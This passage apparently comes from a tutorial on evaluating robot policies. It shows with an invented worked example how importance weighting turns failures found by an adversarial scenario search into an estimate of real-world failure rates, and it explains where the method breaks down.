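$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

Each failure is weighted by how often that kind of scenario occurs in real life relative to how often the search selected it.

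Suppose a full mug stands behind a box in 2% of real tasks, but the search spends half of its 1,000 episodes on that case. All the numbers here are invented:

| Scenario | Real share $p$ | Search share $q$ | Weight $p/q$ | Episodes | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mug behind a box | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 500 | 300 | 12.0 |
| Everything else | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 500 | 10 | 19.6 |
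| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | 310 | 31.6 |

The robot failed in 31% of the search's episodes, but its estimated failure rate in real use is 31.6 / 1,000, or about 3.2%. Most failures in real use come from ordinary scenarios, even though these produced only 10 of the 310 failures in the search.

The search measured the failure rate for full mugs behind boxes far more precisely than a random batch would have, because it ran 500 such episodes instead of about 20. It did not improve the estimate of the overall rate. The 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 1,000 episodes drawn at random from real use, because each of the ten ordinary failures now has nearly double the weight. Weights can be much larger than that. If a scenario makes up 10% of real use but only 0.1% of the search, its weight is 100, and a single failure adds ten percentage points to the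 estimate.

The method fails when $q$ is zero for a scenario that really occurs. Suppose 1% of real mugs hang on a hook, the robot drops every one of them, and the search never proposes a hook. The estimated failure rate will be one percentage point too low because there are no hook episodes to weight. A tester who has listed hooks among the real scenarios can notice the gap, because the average weight over all episodes will be about 0.99 instead of 1. If nobody thought of hooks, the other categories will appear to add up to 100% and the average will look correct.

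$p$ is usually unknown too. The same 1,000 episodes give an estimate of 4.9% if full mugs stand behind boxes in 5% of real tasks instead of 2%, and 2.6% if they do in 1%. A company with robots already in people's homes could count such situations in its records, but a developer testing a first product has no records. Crash reports don't supply $p$ for driving, because they leave out journeys without a crash.

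Even $q$ can be hard to obtain. A search changes which scenarios it is likely to generate after every result, so $q$ differs from one episode to the next. RVSG gets its situations from GPT-4.1 without the probability of each one, and FATE-VLA runs the highest-scoring candidate instead of sampling one at random. The tester could count scenarios by category afterwards, as in the table, but this works only if the scenes within each category are typical of real ones. If the search picked the tallest boxes and the fullest mugs, the 60% failure rate in the first row is too high, and reweighting the category won't correct it.

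Running two batches is usually simpler. The tester spends part of the budget on scenarios drawn at random from a fixed mix that resembles real use as closely as possible, and calculates the failure rate only from those. The rest of the budget goes to the search, and the tester lists the failures it finds and their causes, without a failure rate.
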